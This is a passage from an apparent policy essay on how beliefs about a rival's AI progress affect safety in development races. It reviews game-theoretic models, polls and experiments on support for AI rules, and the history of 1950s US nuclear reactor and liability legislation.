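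Bova and colleagues studied one way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and the teams think money for good causes is only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.96. The promise would be difficult to enforce because, as they acknowledge, a company with such a windfall might have the power to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, and this would be an even bigger problem with a government.

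### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). In the second condition, each team knows only its own capability *c* and chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In the third, teams have full information, as in the earlier derivation. Safety is capped at 1 in all three conditions.

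With two teams, their formulas give these disaster risks:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows anything | Teams know only their own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A small cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning when it knows nothing, but the same cut may decide the race when it knows that a rival is just behind.

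Correcting a mistaken belief can therefore make a disaster more likely. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is 0.6 ahead, with enmity at 1. It chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.4, and the risk of disaster is a little over 60 percent. If the leader learns its true lead, it chooses 0.2 and stays in first place, and the risk rises to 80 percent. At this level of enmity, correcting the belief raises the risk whenever the leader thought its lead was more than twice its true size.

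In the model, a leader who learns that its rival is further behind than it thought chooses more safety, unless it was already completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in who wins. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. For instance, a state that is 0.2 ahead has a 60 percent chance of winning when the paper's measure of decisiveness is 2, and a 98 percent chance when it is 20.

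When the model includes luck, letting both states see each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost settles who wins. Published tests like CAISI's should therefore reduce the danger on balance, unless the AI race is that decisive. DeepSeek and Moonshot both did better than many forecasters expected with far less computing power than their American competitors, which suggests that measurable advantages are not so decisive.

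Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of the effects of overestimating a rival. They quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

### Believing that the rival will not stop

A developer can know exactly how good a rival's models are and still be wrong about what the rival will do next. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) presents a model in which beliefs about the rival's next move can determine the outcome. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, at a fraction *g* of full speed. If the more advanced firm goes above that level, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit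 grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing with a single number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing cannot last, because either firm gains by racing ahead. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. Between these limits, either pattern can last once both firms expect it.

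In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level at the safe limit would each earn 16 percent more by pacing than by racing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival that never does earns 1.5 percent less than if it kept racing. It therefore races if it expects the rival to race, although both would prefer to slow down. An American government that wrongly believed Beijing was racing to AGI could start a real race in this way, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh fears. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

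Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy a model. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months ends up three months ahead of a rival that kept to the agreed pace. When danger is in the middle range and the hazard's ceiling is low enough, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short. They suggest that evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay. Such delays do occur, as Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

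In a paper from July, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had asked how much a firm must trust its rival before it will stop. In that model stopping is permanent, and each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each also thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops under any circumstances. With the numbers from one of their examples, the results are:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
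|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until there is a disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Two rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms become less likely to race forever |

At a 50 percent chance, two rational firms race forever at most about 4 percent of the time. These thresholds are low because endless racing always ends in disaster in this model, so even a small chance that the rival will also stop is worth taking. Somebody who thought disaster unlikely would need much more trust that the rival will stop. But people who fear disaster could somewhat overestimate China's determination and still not be justified in racing. For that, they would have to be nearly certain that China will never stop, which is roughly what Cruz assumes when he talks about killer robots.

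Better monitoring does not always help. When trust is about 8 percent, shortening the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped can at first destroy cooperation, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls to about a quarter of the length at which cooperation broke down.

A pause between countries also becomes harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so a country that cheats can close the same gap faster. If research capacity doubled every year, a gap that would take eight months to close at the start of a pause would take about four and a half months a year later. An estimate of how quickly a rival could catch up that was accurate when the pause began would by then be far too slow.

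### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) that a government might stop work on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent risk of losing control of its AI. The harm from that disaster, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a disaster to be much worse than losing to the most hated rival.

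Their formulas give the value of *C* above which the leading state prefers to pause. The figures below are for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about who will win.

| Lead | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | above 0.4 | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | at any cost | above 1.4 |

The thresholds imply what effect a mistake about the lead would have, although Roussel and colleagues do not study such mistakes. If a disaster is 1.5 times as bad as winning is good, a state with a lead of 0.2 pauses whatever its rival does. If that state wrongly thinks the rival is level with it, it races even if the rival has paused. If a disaster is 3 times as bad as winning is good, a state that made the same mistake would still pause, but only if the rival paused too.

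The result supports a moratorium less than it may seem to. In the formulas, a state that has "paused" can still build superintelligence first, with complete safety, which a country that had truly stopped could not do. The choice is therefore between careful and hasty development. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

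*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, everyone suffers equally from a disaster, so the harm cancels out of each player's calculation and every player races however bad the disaster would be. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a player makes a disaster less likely by holding back. Holding back makes everyone safer if the careful player has a large lead and will probably still win, but if a rival would soon build an equally dangerous system, it only changes who builds it. An official who underestimates the lead will therefore be too easily convinced that holding back wouldn't make anyone safer.

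In the same model, liability could be useful. A developer that has to pay for the harm its own AI causes bears a cost that its rivals do not share, so that cost does not cancel out.

### Warnings that make a rival speed up

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it offered to help defenders fix them. Competitors also learned from the warning how capable the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, November 2026) models this problem with a lab that finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. If the lab publishes, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the lab is far ahead and speed up.

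In Ding's numerical example, the rival speeds up if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the lab has made a major advance. Of the labs that find a danger, 70 percent have made a major advance. Labs with an advance have more to lose if a rival chases them, so only 18 percent of them publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. A rival that accounts for this puts the chance of an advance at exactly 60 percent after a warning, and speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. A warning by itself reduces accident risk by three percentage points, and a rival that speeds up adds four, so the average warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points.

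A rival that forgot how often advanced labs stay silent would put the chance at 70 percent and speed up after every warning. Ding does not consider this mistake, but on the same figures, overestimating the lab that gave the warning would make each warning harmful instead of helpful, raising the accident risk by one point.

Paying labs to publish more warnings has a similar drawback. In the example, a modest reward makes accidents less likely, but a large one makes the rival speed up so much that the warnings do more harm than good. Giving labs a confidential channel to defenders as well as the public one works better. The rival then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

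Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence for the broader claim that labs react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI has said it started an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

### When regulating the race helps

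*To regulate or not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2019) examines when developers need rules at all. In its model, developers compete over multiple rounds for supremacy in an area of AI. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the final prize is much larger than any other cost or income, and the chance of a setback is *p*. Counting the prize as 1 and adjusting for how soon it arrives, each developer can expect:

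| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 33 percent. But a developer who thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will skip precautions unless *p* is above 78 percent. Between those figures, a rule that requires both to take precautions leaves both better off. Below 33 percent, they lose more from slowing down than they gain from avoiding setbacks, and above 78 percent they would take precautions without the rule.

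Distrust widens the range. A developer who is 90 percent sure the rival is unsafe will skip precautions unless *p* is above 94 percent. Fear of a reckless rival therefore supports a rule that binds both sides, though people usually cite it against rules. It does count against a rule that binds only one side, because a safe developer gets nothing in a race with an unsafe one.

The setback in this model hurts only the developer who took the risk, so it resembles a failed product more than a catastrophe. If unsafe AI also harmed the public, rules would be worth having at lower values of *p*. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of the game in which customers may discover the missing precautions and refuse to buy, which reduces the reward for skipping them.

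### Rivals who look too strong to catch

Overestimating a rival can also reduce racing. A company that is far behind in a patent race may stop spending money on it because it expects to lose, a discouragement effect that economists have studied since the 1980s. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that learns it is far behind might also stop competing for the prize, which would lower the risk. In Ding's model, news of a lab's progress would also slow its rival if the lab's lead looked insurmountable.

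Suppose entering a race costs 10, win or lose, and the prize is worth 100. A country with a 30 percent chance of winning should enter. If it overestimates its rival and puts its chance at 5 percent, it will stay out. The rival then has less reason to hurry and can take more safety precautions, although the country that stayed out is still affected by whatever the rival builds.

This works only if racing leaves the loser worse off. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does not, and because a state that is behind seldom wins, it seldom causes a disaster by racing. Being behind therefore makes it more reckless. When the leader has paused, a state that believes it is 0.2 behind keeps racing unless a disaster would be more than 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state that thinks it is level, the threshold is 1.6 times.

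In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that the reaction of the side that is behind depends on how capable it is and how hostile the two sides are. If it is not very capable, or the hostility is only moderate, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In a laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

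The United States seems very unlikely to give up, even if China looked too strong. It has the money to continue, and many of its leaders regard losing as a disaster. A smaller country, or a company that could earn more by doing something else, might more plausibly be discouraged.

### Countries, finish lines and the price of safety

Most models of international races treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out struggles inside a country, such as an election every four years. This simplification also leaves out competition between a country's own labs.

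In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's choice of safety level depends only on its lead over the second-place lab. Suppose, with enmity at 1, that the best American lab is 0.1 ahead of the next American lab and 0.6 ahead of the best Chinese one. It chooses a safety level of 0.1 because that is its lead over the next American lab. Overestimating the Chinese lab changes this choice only if the leader comes to believe that the Chinese lab is in second place.

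The government, however, can require the same safety from every American lab, so that they can't undercut each other. It could require a safety level of up to 0.6 before a Chinese lab could overtake them. A government that thought China was only 0.2 behind would stop at 0.2. In this example, the overestimate doesn't change the labs' own choices, but it makes the government give up most of the safety it could have required.

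*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one lab with a rule for all labs. It models three labs progressing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less because its rivals slow down only partially. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and calls them illustrative. A foreign lab outside the common rule would reduce the rule's benefit.

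Armstrong and colleagues' race has one finish line, after which nothing else matters. Developers would still race without one, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, where profits depend on relative position at every moment. With a finish line, though, a small lead at the right time can be worth everything. If the loser can build the same technology a year later, losing is less bad, which means lower enmity and more safety in the formula. But the loser may then still cause a disaster with its own system, however careful the winner was.

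All of these conclusions depend on how much safety slows a team down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract all of *s* from a team's score. If only a fraction *k* of *s* is subtracted, the same derivation gives *s* = min(1, Δ/*ke*). With enmity at 1 and *k* at 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. The leader in the earlier example, who was 0.6 ahead but thought it was 0.2 ahead, would therefore be completely safe despite the mistake.

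Slowing down does not always improve safety either. In Gan's model it helps because safety researchers keep learning in the extra months. If they learned nothing, and the danger came from using powerful models rather than from building new ones, a slower race would only prolong exposure to it. A rule that delays developers without improving their safety work could therefore be bad even if China were years behind. A rule that barely delays developers, such as a duty to publish a safety protocol, is close to the case where *k* is tiny, so an official's opinion of China should hardly affect whether they support it.

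## Surveys and experiments on rivalry and support for AI rules

Models of AI races assume that people accept more danger when a rival is close. Few researchers have tested this with real people, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether exaggerating a rival's strength makes people accept weaker AI rules. The existing experiments and polls each address part of that question.

### A race in the laboratory

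For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), researchers paired strangers online and had each run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

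Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned one point each, and two unsafe players earned two each. When one player was safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

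The table shows what these rules imply for a nine-round race (the expected length) and how often people actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Points for being unsafe once against a safe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

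At the two higher levels of risk, two reckless players do far worse than two careful ones. But a single unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival, so players still have reason to be somewhat reckless even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Players in Armstrong and colleagues' model face the same incentive.

The researchers recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Neither of the main preregistered predictions held. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers measured that taste before the race by offering six gambles, from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, were unsafe significantly more often.

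The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Some of this probably reflects pairs who were reckless throughout, rather than players reacting to each other. In a second analysis that allows for such pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

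The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When both had been unsafe, the same estimates imply that the player in front was, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers also found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need replication before anyone relies on them.

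Players always saw exactly how far ahead or behind they were, so none of them could overestimate a rival's progress. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, if people react more to a rival's recklessness than to its position in the race, a false belief that China ignores safety could do more harm than a false belief about its models' test scores.

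### Telling people about an arms race

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to testing the effect of an exaggerated rival, in a survey of 2,000 Americans that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in January 2019. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, they randomly divided people into four groups and told all of them that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing else. The other three each read one more text:

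- The nationalist text argued for heavy investment to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior American security official claimed that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it on a path to winning.
- The war-risk text warned that racing could cause catastrophic accidents, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning about accidents, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of the world.

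People then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even at the cost of some American advantages. GovAI's *Appendix B* gives these results:

| Extra text | Agreed with military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
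| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project did not make people want more military AI. Only the war-risk text had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, which apparently refers to the average score on a five-point scale. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

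This is weak evidence that alarming claims about China have no effect. With about 500 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five points. Even the group that read no extra text had just been told about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of more alarm rather than of any alarm. The questions were also about military spending and cooperation, not rules for AI companies, and someone could believe the memo and still want companies to test their models.

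In a separate experiment in the same survey, half of the respondents rated American AI research and half rated Chinese AI research. Fifty-three percent called Chinese research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent for American research. GovAI therefore recommended testing how opinions would change if people had accurate information about both countries' AI.

Nobody seems to have since published such a test or a replication of the arms-race experiment. Researchers could run the test without much difficulty by telling half of a sample about CAISI's estimates of the capability gap, telling the other half nothing, and asking everyone about pre-release review. With about 1,500 people in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect.

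A much larger experiment measured support for AI rules but did not include a rival. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first.

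Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the preference in China was too small to be statistically significant. Across all seven countries, people preferred safety about as strongly for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace. This is a little surprising if fear of rivals makes people careless, since rivals matter most in war. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents that a safer policy might help an enemy.

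### Polls that set safety against China

Change Research put that trade-off to voters more directly in a survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most preferred tighter regulation, even if that meant "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also preferred stricter rules, even if these made American companies less competitive.

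The pollsters said the United States might lose its lead, so a voter could choose stricter rules while doubting that they would cause that loss. The question also assumed that the United States was ahead, but many people told Pew Research Center that China was. Those people might answer differently if asked about falling further behind.

Voters care about the competition. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 Americans rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI. Thirty-seven percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. When they rated their concern about China becoming the leader, 38 percent gave a 10 and 72 percent gave at least a 6. RAND did not ask what people would give up for an American lead, so its results are compatible with Change Research's.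 Most voters in the March 2025 survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China down.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor in March 2026, reports a poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology. The poll appears to have measured support for each statement separately, without making people choose between them. If, for example, 80 percent of people like guardrails and 70 percent want to beat China, at least 50 percent want both, and the poll does not show which they would give up. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, paid for the poll and has a stake in the result because its members fear that AI will replace them or copy their work.

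The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates more caution in AI development, publishes its full questions, which makes its polls easier to judge. Its *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports responses from 2,830 likely voters in January 2026. They supported a bill requiring safety tests before release by 76 percent to 10, after reading opponents' argument that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. They supported another bill by 58 percent to 23, after reading opponents' argument that it "could slow American AI development and let China get ahead".

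Support for the second bill was 18 points lower, but the mention of China may not be the only reason, because the bills were very different. The second did not require tests but reduced companies' legal liability if they tested voluntarily. Since 68 percent of the same voters wanted to hold companies liable for serious harm, some may have disliked the bill because it was too generous to companies. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, the pollsters would have had to describe the same bill to everyone and mention China to only a random half.

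Another pair of questions in that poll shows how much the wording matters. 62 percent of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe when the alternative was no regulation, but only 22 percent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety measures.

Wording also determines whether rivalry with China appears as a reason for or against restrictions on AI. Asked for their priority in AI policy, 69 percent of the voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 21 percent chose giving developers freedom to innovate. This question presents rivalry as a reason for restrictions. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that legislators cite the race with China to support very different policies, and quotes Representative Andy Barr warning of defeat because China was building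 coal-fired power plants. Someone persuaded by his argument may want more power plants but have no opinion on safety tests.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, asked 1,202 adults whether AI should be tested before companies, banks or agencies could use it for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. Respondents saw arguments for and against the tests before answering. Sixty percent found the argument that such caution would hurt innovation convincing, yet 79 percent favoured the tests, so at least 39 percent must have done both.

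Rivalry came up only in a question about a treaty banning weapons that decide on their own when to fire. Sixty percent of respondents found the case against the treaty convincing. That case combined a warning that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage with claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and would keep soldiers safer. Even with all three points, it was no more convincing than the argument about innovation.

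Majorities favored caution even before DeepSeek R1. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, reported by TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing to be first. Later polls suggest that R1 did not reverse this preference, but the polls' questions differ too much to measure any smaller change. All of these trade-off polls came before Kimi K3.

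Even a perfectly worded poll would not predict how people vote. Poll respondents can choose safety over a lead without giving anything up, but voters also have to consider a candidate's positions on issues such as taxes and immigration. During a campaign, they would also hear the race argument many times, perhaps with a new Chinese model in the news. Still, the polls make it hard to argue that voters are demanding weaker rules because of China.

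### Legislators and officials

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling legislators or officials about a strong rival changes their support for AI safety rules. In the closest study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails emphasised technological competition and others ethics. Some told a story, some gave expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank.

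*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that measured whether anyone in a legislator's office clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised this engagement by 34 percent over the control group, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators of both parties responded equally to competition and ethics, so the China story drew no special attention, at least in 2021. But a legislator might click on a story about China in order to write a stricter law, a weaker one, or none.

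*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Officials' opinions can evidently change quickly, but the survey did not test whether beliefs about China contributed to the change.

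Results from the public may not apply to the people who write the rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other respondents. Legislators mostly belong to that group. They also hear from companies and intelligence agencies, and they may expect voters to blame them if China takes the lead, which respondents in these polls did not have to consider.

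## Earlier laws shaped by fear of a rival's technology

Nobody has run the experiment on legislators, so the best evidence of how they react to a strong rival is their past behavior. Americans feared British and Soviet reactors in the 1950s, Soviet satellites after 1957, and Japanese computers and memory chips in the 1980s. Congress usually responded by spending money. It also eased two important rules on domestic companies, limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents and reducing the damages for antitrust violations in joint research.

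### The race to build reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on nuclear technology, under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). By 1953 private companies wanted to build power stations, but the country had plenty of coal and oil. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the US nuclear regulator, concludes that America would not need nuclear electricity for at least a generation. The most prominent reason to hurry was international prestige.

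Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1953 that losing the lead in nuclear power would be a major setback to America's position in the world. Thomas Murray, another commissioner, warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". A more practical concern, reported by Time, was that Belgium and South Africa, which both produced uranium, were demanding to know how to build reactors in return for it.

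In 1954 Congress ended the government monopoly and let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence. In a Justice Department (1957) account of the change, Attorney General Herbert Brownell said that Britain and the Soviet Union were already making great headway by 1953 and that the United States faced a worldwide race.

The Soviet Union and Britain did open nuclear power stations before the United States. A small Soviet reactor at Obninsk began supplying electricity in June 1954, and Britain opened the much larger Calder Hall in October 1956. Shippingport, the first full-scale American nuclear power station, started up in December 1957. But Calder Hall's main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons, and the Soviet Union fell far short of its plan to build at least 2,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960. Its first large civilian stations opened only in 1964.

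Lewis Strauss, Dean's successor, judged the competition better than most. In June 1956, according to the Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, he said the United States led the world in peaceful atomic energy and was "not engaged in a kilowatt race". He was defending his own programme, but he also privately told President Eisenhower that reports of a Soviet lead were untrue. The light-water reactor, which the US Navy had developed for submarines, later became the most common type in the world.

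Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee disagreed with Strauss. Time's *Atomic Power* reported that 58 companies had pledged an estimated $358 million towards reactors, but Gore thought private industry was too slow and America was losing what he called "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". He and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the AEC build several types of reactor itself.

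The Senate passed the Gore-Holifield bill, but in July 1956 the House voted 203 to 191 to send it back to committee, which killed it. Republicans preferred private development, and Democrats from coal states did not want nuclear power at all. After Strauss left, Gore called the AEC's programme a miserable failure and proposed spending $1 billion on advanced reactors by 1965, according to Time's *Atomic Energy*.

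### The limit on nuclear liability

The government had chosen private development, so it needed companies to build reactors, but the companies were worried about accidents. Insurers formed pools that could cover about $60 million per reactor. That was far more than the $15 million they had offered any other industry at most, but far less than the worst accident might cost.

In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that an extreme reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The few experts willing to guess the chance of a major release of radioactive material put it between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Brookhaven warned that these numbers had no demonstrable basis in fact.

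Even the most pessimistic guess at the likelihood of a $7 billion accident, taken literally, implies an expected loss of only $70,000 a year per reactor. Insurers quoted $250,000 a year for private coverage of the planned Dresden station in Illinois. On those figures, a company could have borne the expected annual loss, but no company could have survived the accident itself.

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. It required reactor owners to carry private insurance, provided up to $500 million in government money for each accident, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. In the worst accident Brookhaven considered, that sum would have covered about 8 percent of property losses, unless Congress voted to pay more.

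Fear of the Soviet Union does not explain the size of the limit. James Ramey, the staff director of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC had first proposed unlimited government coverage, but Anderson thought colleagues worried about the budget would reject it.

Rivalry also played only a small part in the hearings. In Mazuzan and Walker's account, witnesses in 1956 and 1957 talked mostly about insurance, accidents and who should pay. Atomic Energy Commission minutes describe protection from catastrophic losses as a way to encourage companies to build and operate reactors. The act, *Public Law 85-256* (1957), lists its purposes as protecting the public and encouraging the industry. Competition with the Soviet Union helps explain why the government wanted private reactors in the 1950s rather than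 the 1970s, but Congress changed the liability rules because companies refused to build without the change.

That refusal may have been partly a bargaining position. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, first told Congress that the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. Once a federal programme looked likely, it said it would build the reactor but not fuel it. When the bill stalled in 1956, industry representatives assured Strauss that the delay would not hold up their work. In March 1957 General Electric told Congress it would stop work on Dresden if the bill failed again. Nobody can know whether it would have, but a company that expects Congress to pay has good reason to say it cannot proceed otherwise.

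People's views on the race did not predict their views on the liability limit. Holifield, who had insisted that America must not take second place, opposed Price-Anderson in both years. He wanted the government to build reactors quickly, but at isolated sites, and he thought the act would encourage companies to risk human lives. Strauss denied that there was a race and lobbied for the act. In January 1956, a panel led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney called federal insurance a last resort. Four months later, McKinney argued in *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy as an Instrument in International Relations* (1956) for using peaceful atomic energy abroad to meet the Soviet threat.

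The act also made licensing stricter. In 1956 the AEC had approved construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit despite doubts among its own safety advisers, and it had been reluctant to release their report. In response, Anderson added three provisions to the liability bill that made the advisory committee permanent by law, made its reports on reactors public, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the rest of the bill.

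The safety advisers had been right to worry about the Detroit reactor. Part of its fuel melted in 1966, although little radioactive material escaped. After the much more serious accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the limit. No American reactor accident has caused losses above the limit, so what would happen to victims in that case remains untested.

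### Sputnik and what it did not prove

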